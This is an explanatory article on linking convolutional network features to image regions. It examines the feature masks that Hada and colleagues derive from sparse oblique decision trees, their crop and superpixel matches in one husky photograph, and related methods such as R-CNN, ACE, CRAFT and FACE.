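# Linking neural network features to image regions with crops and superpixels

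## Features, image regions and the claim that links them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a class, such as "Siberian husky" or "school bus". The classic design is the convolutional neural network, which computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called features, between the pixels and the class. The network learns to compute these features by training on labelled pictures, so nobody assigns them a meaning in advance. Researchers can sometimes find a small group of features that determines the class. To learn what the group responds to, some researchers search the picture for a part whose features are similar, and propose that part as what the group detects. Whether this inference is sound depends on how the network computes its features, what "similar" means, and what the highlighted part is supposed to show.

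### From pixels to features, and from features to a class

The basic operation is convolution, in which a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through an example with a 3 × 3 image, whose pixel values run from 0 to 8, and a 2 × 2 filter with the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the top left corner the sum is 0·0 + 1·1 + 3·2 + 4·3 = 19, and the other three positions give 25, 37 and 43. Arranged by position in a 2 × 2 grid, these four sums form a feature map, which is the grid of outputs from one filter.

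In a second example from the chapter, the filter has two weights side by side, 1 and −1, and the picture is white with a black band down the middle. The output is 1 along the left edge of the band, −1 along the right edge and 0 everywhere else, so the map records both a kind of content (a vertical edge) and its location. Real networks learn their filters, and most learned filters are much harder to describe than this one.

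After the sum, most networks apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). It would keep the band's left edge and erase its right edge. Features after a ReLU are never negative.

A deep network stacks many such layers, each running its filters over the feature maps of the layer before, so a number far up the stack depends on a patch of pixels (its receptive field) much larger than any single filter. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG networks, which are a simple example. Their filters are almost all 3 × 3, with a ReLU after each layer. At five points, a max-pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 window, which halves the height and width of the maps. The number of filters per layer grows from 64 to 512.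 Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before, and a softmax then turns the final scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

It is natural to cut a network like this in two. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, a study that joined selected groups of features to crops and superpixels, write the whole network as f(x) = g(F(x)), where x is the picture:

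z = F(x) (from image to features)

y = g(z) (from features to class)

Here z is the feature vector, which lists all the features at the chosen layer in a fixed order, and y holds one softmax value per class. The cut can go anywhere, but the interesting cuts lie between the very start, where the features are just the pixels, and the very end, where they are the class scores. Hada and colleagues call the split an operational definition because training never builds the two parts separately. In VGG, the change from convolutional to fully connected layers is an obvious place to cut, but in some other designs, such as residual networks, the boundary is blurred.

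Their own version of VGG classifies 64 × 64 pixel images into 16 classes. They split the network after the last convolutional layer, where four pooling steps have shrunk each map to 4 × 4 positions. With 512 filters, that makes 512 × 16 = 8,192 features. Each feature is identified by the filter that produced it and its position in that filter's map. The classifier g takes all the features as one long list.

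### Feature masks, crops and superpixels

A feature mask is a rule for editing z on its way into g. It keeps some features, sets others to zero, and may add small constants. In the notation of Hada and colleagues the masked features are

z̄ = μ× ⊙ z + μ⁺

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, μ× contains (in the simplest version) ones and zeros, and μ⁺ contains the small constants. Take a network with only four features and let z = (3, 0, 2, 5). A mask that keeps the first two and adds 0.1 to each gives z̄ = (3.1, 0.1, 0, 0). The constants are there as insurance: if every kept feature happened to be zero for some picture, multiplying by one would leave nothing to push the decision either way.

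A feature mask blocks numbers inside the network and leaves the image unchanged. It doesn't specify which pixels to look at, so anyone who wants to display it as a part of the image has to find that part by other means. There are two common kinds of candidate region.

A crop is a part of the image, selected by hand or by a fixed window, that goes into the network without the rest. Cropping changes the part's surroundings. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that the network pads the borders of a crop's feature maps with zeros, whereas in the whole image the values there come from the neighbouring parts.

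A superpixel is a small connected group of similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm produces. The best-known algorithm is probably SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) proposed in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*. The user chooses the number of superpixels, K, and the algorithm places K centres on a regular grid over a picture of N pixels. The grid spacing is S = √(N/K), or about 22 pixels for a 224 × 224 picture divided into 100 superpixels. The algorithm moves any centre that lies on an edge in the picture away from that edge. It then assigns every pixel to the nearest centre in its neighbourhood, moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats these two steps. Ten rounds are enough for most pictures. Finally, it reassigns stray pixels to a neighbouring superpixel so that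 each superpixel is connected.

"Nearest" combines colour and position:

D = √( d_c² + m² (d_s / S)² )

with d_c the distance in colour, d_s the distance in pixels and m a setting for compactness. A large m gives tidy, blocky superpixels. A small m gives ragged ones that follow the outlines in the picture more closely. The colours are in CIELAB coordinates, chosen, as *gSLICr* (2015) explains, because small distances in that space are perceptually uniform.

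SLIC draws superpixel boundaries where colour changes, without using the network. A husky's grey back and white belly may therefore fall in different superpixels, while its belly may share one with the snow behind it. Superpixels are also irregular, and the network requires a full rectangle of pixels, so running a superpixel through it means filling the rest of the rectangle with something such as flat grey.

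### Two measures of resemblance

To say that a crop's features resemble the masked features, one needs a number. Two are usual. For feature vectors a and b with n entries each, cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + … + aₙ²)

and Euclidean distance is

d(a, b) = √( (a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)² )

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It ranges from −1 to 1, but only from 0 to 1 for ReLU outputs, which have no negative entries. Euclidean distance is 0 for identical vectors, has no upper limit, and depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them.

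Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree about which region matches best. Suppose the masked features are (4, 2, 0, 0). Crop A gives (2, 1, 0, 0), the same pattern at half strength. Crop B gives (4, 2, 1, 1), which has the right strength but also slight activity in features that the mask set to zero. Cosine similarity ranks A higher (1.00 against 0.95), while Euclidean distance ranks B closer (1.41 against 2.24). Comparing only the two features that the mask kept makes B a perfect match on both measures. None of these choices is wrong, but each can highlight a different part of the picture, so a statement that two sets of features "resemble" each other is incomplete without the measure and the features compared.

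### Resemblance, sufficiency and use

Now suppose that a method has highlighted a region. A reader can take the highlight to mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is resemblance, which means that this region's features are closer to the selected ones than those of any other candidate tried. Resemblance only ranks the candidates, so one always comes first, even when they all match badly. It also doesn't require the region to be in the picture. A patch from a different photograph might score just as high, even though the network cannot have used that patch when processing the picture.

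Sufficiency is a stronger claim. A sufficient region, shown alone, reproduces the feature pattern or the prediction, and it matters which. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, use the prediction. They look for a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original class when a masking value replaces everything else. In one of their pictures, which a network labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, a very small set of pixels passes this test with a confidence of only 0.04. The top class is the same, but there is little reason to expect the underlying features to be the same.

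Use is a claim about this image as a whole: the region's content, with everything else in place, helped to give the selected features the values they had. The usual test is to change or hide the region and see what happens. If its removal from the whole image destroys the feature pattern or the prediction, the region is necessary. Necessity is good evidence of use, though use does not require it, because two parts of a picture may each do the same work. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* has a name for a cause of this kind. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) calls it sufficient but unnecessary: putting the input in a certain range is enough to bring about the output, yet the output can also occur without it. (A "region" in that paper is a set of possible input values and need not be a patch of the picture.)

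Sufficiency does not settle the matter, because a region that produces a class by itself may stop producing it when more of the picture is restored. Kelly and Chockler show a set of pixels that is enough for an image classifier to output "ladybug". When a few more pixels from the same photograph are restored (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number), the class changes to "adolescent newt". With the whole photograph, it is "ladybug" again.

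To illustrate the differences, suppose a picture shows a husky standing in snow in front of a fence, the network classifies it as "Siberian husky", and a feature mask keeps the features that decide this class. The cases below are invented, but the design of a convolutional network doesn't rule them out.

- A superpixel of snow comes top of the ranking, because the fence matches worse and the dog is in too many small pieces for any one of them to score well. Run alone, the snow gives only a faint version of the selected features, and the class is no longer "Siberian husky". There is resemblance without sufficiency.
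- A crop of the dog's head, run alone, reproduces the selected features almost exactly. In the full photograph, though, those features hardly move when someone paints over the head. Max pooling is one way this could come about: it passes on only the largest of four neighbouring values, so a strong response to the snow beside the muzzle can shut out a response to the muzzle that would have got through in the crop. The head is sufficient, and in this photograph the network did not use it for those features.
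- The selected features respond to dark fur against a white ground. Hide the dog or hide the snow and they vanish, so the network used both. Neither produces them alone, and a search by resemblance may well pass over both.

Snow is a plausible explanation. In a simplified model of their network's classifier, Hada and colleagues found that the classes seemed to be grouped more by background than by the animal or object. The husky shares a branch with the white wolf, tiger cat, goose and lion, all land animals in natural surroundings such as forest, snow or grass. This is their interpretation of a diagram, and removing the snow from the pictures would be a more direct test.

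### Three approaches and four assumptions

Researchers tie features to places in an image in roughly three ways, and the three do not bear equally on the claims above.

One can feed F only the region, as a crop or a superpixel, and compare the output with the masked features. This measures resemblance directly and, given a threshold for "close enough", sufficiency. It doesn't test whether F uses the region when processing the whole image, because the whole image only supplies the target vector for the comparison.

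One can instead read the location from the network's own grid. Every feature in a convolutional layer has a position in its feature map, so locating it only requires enlarging the map to the size of the image and laying it on top. The values then come from the whole image, with the dog and the snow both present. This method assumes that the top left cell of the map corresponds to the top left of the image, which needs to be checked.

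A third method is to hide parts of the whole image and record how far the selected features fall. Of the three, this comes closest to testing whether the network uses a region. Its weakness is the filler, since a grey patch adds something new to the image and can change the output for reasons unrelated to the content it covers.

Anyone who goes from a highlighted region to a statement about what the network used relies on some or all of four assumptions:

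1. A region keeps its features when someone cuts it out of the image.
2. A place in the feature grid corresponds to the same place in the image.
3. Similar feature vectors come from similar image content.
4. The region that matches best is the region that the network used.

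## Matching a feature mask to a crop or to superpixels

Hada and colleagues set out to learn which features of a network decide each class, and most of their evidence concerns that question. The crop and the superpixels appear late in the work, in one figure about one photograph. There they look for parts of the photograph that match the feature mask, so what a match means depends on how they built the mask.

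### A decision tree in place of the classifier

A decision tree classifies an image by a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test sits at a node and sends the image to the left or the right child, and the leaf at the end of the path holds a class label. In the usual kind of tree a test looks at a single number, such as whether feature 17 exceeds 0.4. Hada and colleagues use an oblique tree, whose tests look at weighted sums:

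if w·z + b ≥ 0, go right; otherwise go left

Here w holds one weight for each feature in z, and b is a constant bias. Each node has its own w and b. In a sparse oblique tree, most of the weights are zero, so a reader can list the features that matter at each node.

The tree replaces the classifier g, and F is unchanged. This is easier than imitating the whole network from pixels, which earlier researchers had managed with trees only for very small networks. To train the tree, Hada and colleagues ran the training images through F and paired each image's 8,192 features with its true label. The true labels nearly match the network's own predictions, which would have been the more obvious choice for training an imitation, because the network gets only 0.2% of the training images wrong.

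Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*, introduced the training algorithm, Tree Alternating Optimization. It minimises

classification loss + λ · (sum of the absolute values of all the weights)

where a larger λ puts a higher price on non-zero weights. The algorithm starts from a complete tree with random weights and improves some of the nodes while it holds the others fixed. At a leaf, the best label is the commonest class among the images that arrive there. At any other node, the algorithm works out which child would currently give the smaller loss for each arriving image, and then fits a sparse linear rule that sends the images to those children. If the penalty drives every weight at a node to zero, the node no longer separates anything and the algorithm removes it.

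Hada and colleagues started from a tree of 127 nodes, ran 40 rounds, and repeated this for a range of values of λ. They had 1,300 images for each of the 16 classes and used 200 per class for testing. On the 3,200 test images, the network has an error of 6.79% and the tree they chose to imitate it (λ = 1) has an error of 7.90%, or about 36 more mistakes. The tree has 39 nodes and uses 1,366 of the 8,192 features. Its predictions also agree with the network's on almost every image. That agreement matters more here than the error, since two classifiers can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

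A sparser tree, with λ = 33, has exactly one leaf per class, uses 408 features and has a test error of 9.56%. In this tree, Hada and colleagues saw the classes grouped by background. One branch contains land animals, including the husky. Another holds the warplane, airliner, school bus, fire engine and sports car, which they describe as man-made objects often found on roads. A third groups the container ship and speedboat with the killer whale, bald eagle and coral reef. The goldfish, which appears in fishbowls rather than the sea in the training pictures, is placed separately. Within the land animals, the husky's nearest neighbour is the goose, while the white wolf, which looks far more like a husky, is paired with the tiger cat.

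The shape of this tree stays the same over a wide range of λ. But training rewards a tree for separating classes, not for placing similar ones side by side, so any single pair of neighboring classes is only weak evidence that the two are similar.

### From the signs of the weights to a mask

The signs of the weights determine the masks if the features are non-negative and the bias is zero or close to it. The ReLU guarantees the first condition, and Hada and colleagues found that the second held at the nodes of their chosen tree.

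Take one node and sort the features into three sets: S₊, whose weights are positive, S₋, whose weights are negative, and S₀, whose weights are zero. The features in S₀ contribute nothing, so the node's sum is

w·z = (sum of wⱼzⱼ over S₊) + (sum of wⱼzⱼ over S₋)

Because no feature is negative, the part from S₊ is at least zero and the part from S₋ is at most zero. Setting every feature in S₋ to zero leaves only the part from S₊, so the image goes right. This holds for every image, whatever its content. Setting the features in S₊ to zero instead sends every image left.

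The mask's small constants matter when the remaining features are all zero for an image, because the rule sends ties to the right even when the goal was to go left. The constants also move the sum away from the boundary, which makes the real network more likely to behave as the tree does.

Suppose a node has weights w = (1, 2, −3, 0) and zero bias, and an image has features z = (3, 0, 2, 5). The weighted sum is 3 + 0 − 6 + 0 = −3, so the image goes left. Zeroing the third feature raises the sum to 3, so the image goes right. The fourth feature has zero weight, so it can take any value. The mask for this node is therefore (1, 1, 0, ∗), where ∗ means "anything".

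A single node only chooses between two branches. To bring every image to class k, Hada and colleagues write down a mask for each node on the path to that class's leaf and combine the masks feature by feature. A feature gets 0 if any node's mask has 0 for it, 1 if at least one mask has 1 and none has 0, and ∗ otherwise. If the next node on the path has weights (−1, 1, 0, 2) and the image again has to go right, that node's mask is (0, 1, ∗, 1) and the combined mask is (0, 1, 0, 1). The first feature would help at the first node, but it is set to 0 because it would do harm at the second. A long path could in principle set every feature to 0, but sparse weights make that unlikely because each node can require 0 for only a few features.

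With the combined mask and constants of 0.1, the example image's features become (0, 0.1, 0, 5.1). The sum is 0.2 at the first node and 10.3 at the second, so the image goes right both times. The whole 0.2 at the first node comes from the added constant, because the only remaining feature with a weight there was zero in this image. This is harmless for controlling the class but awkward for finding the masked features in the picture, because part of the target never came from the picture.

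The condition on the bias is also worth checking. In the short version that Hada and colleagues presented at a 2024 workshop of the data-mining conference KDD, the caption under the one-leaf-per-class tree gives the bias as always zero, but the drawing shows −1.07 at one node and −0.61 at another. An image has to go right at the first of these nodes to reach "goldfish", and a negative bias pushes it left, so zeroing the negative weights alone would not be enough. The masks in the experiments come from the λ = 1 tree and do not have this problem, but it could arise when the recipe is repeated with a different tree.

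### The masks in the original network

This guarantees the outcome only when the tree does the classifying. To find out what happens in the network, Hada and colleagues placed each mask between F and g in the original VGG network and ran every training and test image through the masked network.

With a mask that sends every image to one class, the network almost always predicted that class, and this worked for all 16 classes. Each mask needs only about 200 of the 8,192 features. Hada and colleagues also built masks that turn one class into another, which is possible when the two classes share a parent node, as the fire engine and the school bus do. Most images switched as planned, and a small proportion ended up in a third class. Masks that forbid a class mostly worked, though some images stayed in the forbidden class. When they zeroed everything except the 1,366 features that the tree uses,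 the network's predictions hardly changed, so the other 83% are either redundant or useful for only a few images. The paper presents the results as coloured grids without numerical success rates, so "almost always" cannot be made much more precise.

These tests answer a common objection to explaining a network through an imitation, which is that the explanation may apply only to the imitation. Hada and colleagues raise this objection and agree that it would be risky to infer from the tree alone that the network relies on a feature. They use the tree to choose a group of features, then test that group on the network itself. Even if a different tree had led to different masks, the results would still hold for the masks they tested. Five trees from different random starts gave very similar results, and so did a small network for handwritten digits, where a mask needs about 40 of 800 features.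 Hada and colleagues did not retrain the image network from a new starting point, which could produce quite different features.

Three further controls test whether the small groups are a property of the network's features or any reasonable method would have found some. The table lists these controls alongside the original network and the trees.

| Classifier on the VGG features | Features used | Training error | Test error |
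|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8,192 | 0.2% | 6.79% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 1 | 1,366 | 0% | 7.90% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 33 | 408 | 1.79% | 9.56% |
| Sparse oblique tree on rotated features, λ = 45 | 335 | 1.91% | 11.34% |
| Sparse linear classifier | about 17% of weights non-zero | 1.12% | 9.84% |
| Tree with one feature per test | 619 | 1.97% | 21.2% |

For the rotation, Hada and colleagues multiplied the feature vector z by a dense orthogonal matrix Q, which mixes all the features without losing any information. An oblique tree can undo the mixing by changing its weights from w to Qw, since (Qw)·(Qz) = w·z, so without the penalty the error stays the same. But even if w is mostly zeros, Qw generally has none, so the new tree has to use every feature. At λ = 1, the tree on rotated features did keep all 8,192 of them. It became sparse only at λ = 45, where the test error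 rose to 11.34%.

Hada and colleagues call this much higher than the error with the original features, but the gap is a moderate 1.8 percentage points when compared with the tree of similar sparsity (408 features). The result at λ = 1 is probably better evidence, because the same penalty removed 83% of the original features and none of the rotated ones. Hada and colleagues infer that small groups of features belong to particular classes. They attribute this to the training procedure, arguing that VGG could equally have learned mixed features. This second inference is less secure, because a ReLU acts on each feature separately, so the architecture already treats the original features differently from mixtures of them.

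A linear classifier computes one weighted sum for each class and chooses the class with the largest. With about as many zero weights as the tree, it reaches a test error of 9.84%, two points worse than the tree. Yet the masks that Hada and colleagues built from it failed in the network for every class. So a classifier can be accurate on the features without identifying a group of them that controls a class. The way the masks were built may explain some of the failure. At a tree node, a sum only has to exceed zero, but in a linear classifier the sum for a class has to exceed fifteen others, so keeping the features associated with that class may not be enough. The tree with one feature per test needed 1,381 nodes and still had an error of 21.2%, and its masks also failed.

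### One photograph in five rows

A group of 200 features is only a list of numbers, and Hada and colleagues accept that nobody has a systematic account of what such features encode. (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, later went further by mapping the receptive fields of individual neurons.) Hada and colleagues connect a mask to pixels in a figure that uses a single photograph from outside the dataset. Each of the figure's five rows has a chart of the features and a chart of the network's softmax values. The feature chart divides the features into one group for each of the 16 classes and another for the 6,826 features that the tree ignores, and gives each group's size and average value.

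The first row shows the photograph with no mask. Its softmax chart labels three classes, "Siberian husky", "school bus" and "sports car", which suggests that the scene contains a dog and a vehicle.

In the second row, Hada and colleagues apply the mask that makes the network classify every image as "Siberian husky", so it classifies the photograph as a husky. This result is the target for the next two rows.

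For the third row they cropped the photograph by hand, and according to the caption, the crop's features resemble those of the second row. For the fourth row, also according to the caption, they found the three superpixels whose features most resemble the masked features. This row's softmax chart includes a label for "white wolf", which the first row does not. The three superpixels together apparently give white wolf a visible share of the probability, so it is doubtful how far they reproduce the husky prediction rather than just some of the husky's features.

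The last row again uses a feature mask, this time the one for "bald eagle". The mask raises the softmax value for that class from close to zero to a large value. There is no crop or set of superpixels to go with this mask.

Hada warns on his web page that many figures in the publisher's edition of the 2023 journal article are mislabeled, and he refers readers to the preprint. The preprint's text also contains an error, placing the eagle in a sixth row, which the figure does not have. The workshop version corrects this.

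The only support for the word "resemble" in the captions is the bar charts of group averages. Neither version reports a cosine similarity, a distance or any other measure for the crop or the superpixels, and neither gives a threshold for a good match or an error rate over a set of pictures. Group averages can match even when the individual feature values differ. In a group of four features, for example, the vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) both average 0.5, though they have no active feature in common and their cosine similarity is 0. The figure averages 1,366 features in 16 groups of about 85.

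Another difficulty is that the averages are much higher with a mask than without one. In the workshop version, the axis runs from 0 to 0.27 for the untouched photograph and from 1.12 to 1.26 for the husky mask. Setting features to zero cannot make any of them larger. Averaging over only the surviving features could give a somewhat higher value than averaging over the whole group, but the added constants are the most likely cause of so large a rise. The eagle mask fits this explanation, since its axis runs from 1.32 to 1.37 on a photograph for which the network gave the eagle almost no probability. If the constants are the cause, they make up more of the target than the photograph does.

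The crop's averages, by contrast, lie between 0 and 0.34 and the superpixels' averages between 0 and 0.30, all far below those of the masked features. Any resemblance must therefore be in profile, meaning that the same class groups are higher or lower than the rest. This is hard to judge by eye because the husky mask's axis starts at 1.12, so bars that look alike in its chart and in the regions' charts represent quite different proportions. The mask's tallest bar is at most 13% higher than its shortest, while in the regions' charts one group can be many times as high as another.

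A baseline would have helped more than a finer chart. Hada and colleagues do not compare the crop with the whole photograph, whose features might resemble the masked ones just as well, or with three superpixels drawn at random. The eagle mask would have been an easy control. A search for the three superpixels that best match the eagle features will always return three, and if they matched as well as the husky superpixels did, the husky match would mean little. A control matters because, with the masks applied, the network labels a goldfish or an airliner "Siberian husky" just as it does a dog. The mask's success on this photograph is therefore no evidence that the photograph contains anything that matches it.

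Hada and colleagues compare their masks to experiments in which neuroscientists stimulated around 20 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and triggered, without any visual input, a behaviour that normally follows seeing something. The comparison is apt, and it illustrates the problem for the superpixels, because the stimulation caused the behaviour and nothing in the mouse's dark surroundings corresponds to it.

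### The lowest score and the greatest resemblance

There is a second account of how to choose the superpixels, in the text, and it does not agree with the caption. Hada and colleagues first use the mask for class k to construct a set of features S_k. Then they split a picture into superpixels with an oversegmentation algorithm that they leave unnamed, run each superpixel through F, and compute

s_k = the sum of the superpixel's features over the set S_k

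They report the superpixels with the *lowest* score as the most salient. The procedure takes little computation. Once the sets exist, one can discard the tree and the classifier g and reuse the sets for every new picture.

The paper never defines S_k beyond saying that it comes from the mask. S_k probably contains the features the mask keeps, since those are the features associated with the class. If so, the superpixel that activates them least gets the lowest score. Feature values cannot be negative, so an empty patch with a score of zero would rank ahead of every part of the dog.

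"Lowest" makes sense only if S_k contains the features that the mask sets to zero. A low score then means that a superpixel only weakly activates the features that would lead away from class k. "Lowest" may instead be a slip for "highest", with S_k containing the kept features. The workshop version repeats the preprint's wording, so it doesn't show which reading is right. Under either reading, the score doesn't measure the resemblance described in the caption, because a sum over a set of features ignores how the total is divided among them and leaves out every feature outside the set.

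A small invented example shows how much the choice matters. The mask keeps features 1 and 2, sets features 3 and 4 to zero and, for simplicity, adds no constants, so the masked features are (4, 3, 0, 0). The picture has four superpixels, one of them blank.

| Superpixel | Features | Sum of kept features | Cosine similarity to target | Distance to target | Sum of suppressed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
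| A | (4, 3, 3, 0) | 7 | 0.86 | 3.00 | 3 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 1.4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| C | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 5 | 0.96 | 1.73 | 1 |
| D (blank) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | undefined | 5.00 | 0 |

Three sensible rules give three different answers here. A has the largest sum of kept features, because it contains the full pattern and this score doesn't penalize its strong third feature. B has the highest cosine similarity, because its features are in exactly the right proportion, though at a fifth of the right strength. C has the smallest Euclidean distance, with each of its first three features off by 1.

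The text's rule, in the only sense that makes "lowest" reasonable, gives a tie between B and D, both with a suppressed sum of zero. B is a faint match and D is nothing at all, but this score cannot separate them, because it never checks whether the wanted features are present. If S_k holds the kept features instead, D wins outright. (A real network may well give a blank patch features slightly above zero, because its layers add constants of their own, but that would not make the patch a husky.)

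In this small example, kept sum, cosine similarity and distance all rank A, B and C as the top three, in different orders, so reporting the top three, as the figure does, reduces the disagreement between them. With the dozens of superpixels in a typical photograph, the three lists could easily have none in common. The text also scores superpixels one at a time, whereas the figure shows three together. Adding their separate features does not predict the features the network computes for all three together, because a filter that spans the border between two superpixels receives pixels from both.

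## Other methods that run image parts through the network alone

The husky's crop and superpixels came from one photograph, with no baseline to show how well other regions would have matched. Several better-known methods also run image regions through the network alone, because this is the clearest way to find out how a region affects the features. In a whole photograph, a high feature value may come from the dog, the snow or the combination. If the input contains only the dog's head, the value can come only from the head and whatever fills the space around it. These methods also process thousands or millions of regions, so they can check whether a match recurs.

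### Ranking regions by one feature

The simplest version runs rectangular crops through the network, with no feature mask or similarity measure. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, an object detector, which finds the objects in a picture and draws a box around each. A separate algorithm proposes about 2,000 regions per picture. R-CNN cuts out the rectangle around each region with a narrow margin of its surroundings, so real pixels fill the whole crop and there are no gaps to fill. It then stretches the crop to 227 × 227 pixels, whatever its original shape, and runs it through a convolutional network.

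Girshick and colleagues treat each feature from the last pooling layer, where 256 filters each give a 6 × 6 map, as a detector to learn what it responds to. They compute the feature's value for about 10 million held-out regions, sort the regions from highest to lowest, drop those that overlap a higher-ranked one too much, and display the top 16. One feature's top regions show people, and another's show text. A third feature's top regions include both dog faces and arrays of dots, so someone who saw only one of the dog faces would mistake it for a dog-face detector.

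The published figure covers six filters, which Girshick and colleagues picked as a representative sample. They did not test whether other people would give the features the same names. The top 16 of 10 million regions are also extreme cases, so they reveal little about the moderate values a feature takes in most photographs.

The detection scores give better support for studying regions in isolation. Girshick and colleagues took a network trained only to classify whole pictures and fitted simple linear classifiers to its features for the stretched regions. This method reached a mean average precision (a score out of 100% for finding and labelling objects) of 44.2%, compared with 34.3% for the best of three older detectors. So the features of a region on its own carry a good deal of information about its content. Further training on stretched regions raised the score to 47.3%.

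After that training, an isolated region is the network's normal input. R-CNN therefore doesn't require the check needed for a classifier of whole photographs, like the one that labelled the husky, of whether a region has the same features alone as in the full picture. R-CNN's network never receives the rest of the picture.

### Clustering superpixels by their features

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) compare whole feature vectors instead of single features. Their method, ACE, looks for "concepts", which are groups of image segments that resemble one another, make sense to people and matter for predicting the class. They applied it to Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

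The ACE experiments used 50 pictures from each of 100 classes. SLIC divided each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, which gave 145 segments per picture and 7,250 per class. The large superpixels tend to contain objects, and the small ones textures. ACE enlarges each segment to the full input size without preserving its proportions, and fills the rest of the rectangle with the flat grey that Inception-V3 treats as zero.

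ACE then runs the segments through the network and uses k-means to sort their feature vectors from a late layer into 25 clusters by Euclidean distance. K-means alternates between the same two steps as SLIC, with feature vectors in place of pixels. ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre. It also keeps a cluster only if its segments come from more than half of the 50 pictures, if they come from more than a quarter and number over 50, or if they number over 100.

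*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) criticises this reliance on rules of thumb. It also objects that the images are segmented without using the network, so a segment may not be a meaningful unit for the network. The second objection applies to the husky's superpixels too.

The last step scores each cluster's importance with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures whose class score would rise if their features moved slightly toward the cluster's features. The calculation uses gradients, the rates at which the class score changes as the features change.

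This step is needed because a cluster can be coherent without being important for the class. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so its segments form a coherent cluster, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that the lettering "Police" was important for the class and the asphalt was not. For basketball, the most important cluster contained the players' jerseys, not the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked.

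They also tested the importance scores on 1,000 pictures that were not used to build the clusters. In a test of sufficiency, the five most important concepts alone recovered about 80% of the original accuracy. In a test of necessity, removing those five caused errors on more than 80% of the pictures that the network had classified correctly. Neither test was run on the husky's superpixels. But both tests apply to several concepts together, and five concepts can cover much of a picture.

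In a further test, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network still chose the right class more than 80% of the time for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% of the time for more than half of the classes. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The arrangement of the parts hardly matters for some classes, which is a good argument for studying the parts separately, but the argument is weaker for the other classes.

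### Splitting a crop's features into concepts

The grey filler can leave traces in the features, and each of ACE's segments can belong to only one cluster. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tried to fix both problems. They cut rectangular crops and enlarge them to the input size, so they need no filler. They argue that this is safe because modern networks are trained on crops. The crops come from pictures that the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels.

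CRAFT averages each feature map over its positions, which leaves one number per filter for each crop. It stacks the results in a matrix A with one row per crop and looks for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W

Each column of W is a concept, here meaning a pattern of features, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Non-negative matrix factorisation finds U and W by minimising the sum of squared differences between A and UWᵀ. Fel and colleagues use 25 concepts.

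If two concepts are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), a crop with the features (4, 3, 3) is twice the first concept plus once the second. K-means would have to put the crop in one cluster or the other. Fel and colleagues illustrate each concept with the crops that contain the most of it. For "chain saw", these crops appear to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. When a concept is hard to interpret, they take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorise those crops' features again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

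CRAFT measures importance without gradients. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the features, runs them through the rest of the network and records the output Y. The importance of concept i, its total Sobol index, is

Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all the other multipliers) ] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variation in the output when only concept i's multiplier changes, averaged over settings of the other multipliers. A concept that the classifier ignores has an index of zero. On 100,000 ImageNet images, removing concepts in order of this index lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

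All of this depends on UWᵀ being a fair substitute for the real features. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking images that ResNet-34, a residual network, classified correctly and replacing their features with CRAFT's reconstruction. Accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. The factorisation penalises errors in all features equally, but the classifier weights some features more than others. An error of 0.1 in a feature with a weight of 50 changes a class score by 5.

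Bhusal and colleagues therefore add a second term to the quantity that the factorisation minimises:

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL( g(A) ‖ g(UWᵀ) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are. With this term, accuracy stayed at 100% for every class, as expected, since the term rewards that. The concepts also changed. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranks the head as the most important concept, while FACE ranks the body fur first. People can name both, so we can't tell from ease of naming which one the network relies on more.

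The weakness that Bhusal and colleagues found also affects matched regions. A crop's features can be very close to the masked features and still lead to a different class if the small remaining difference is in features to which the classifier gives large weights.

### Matching a superpixel to the training pictures

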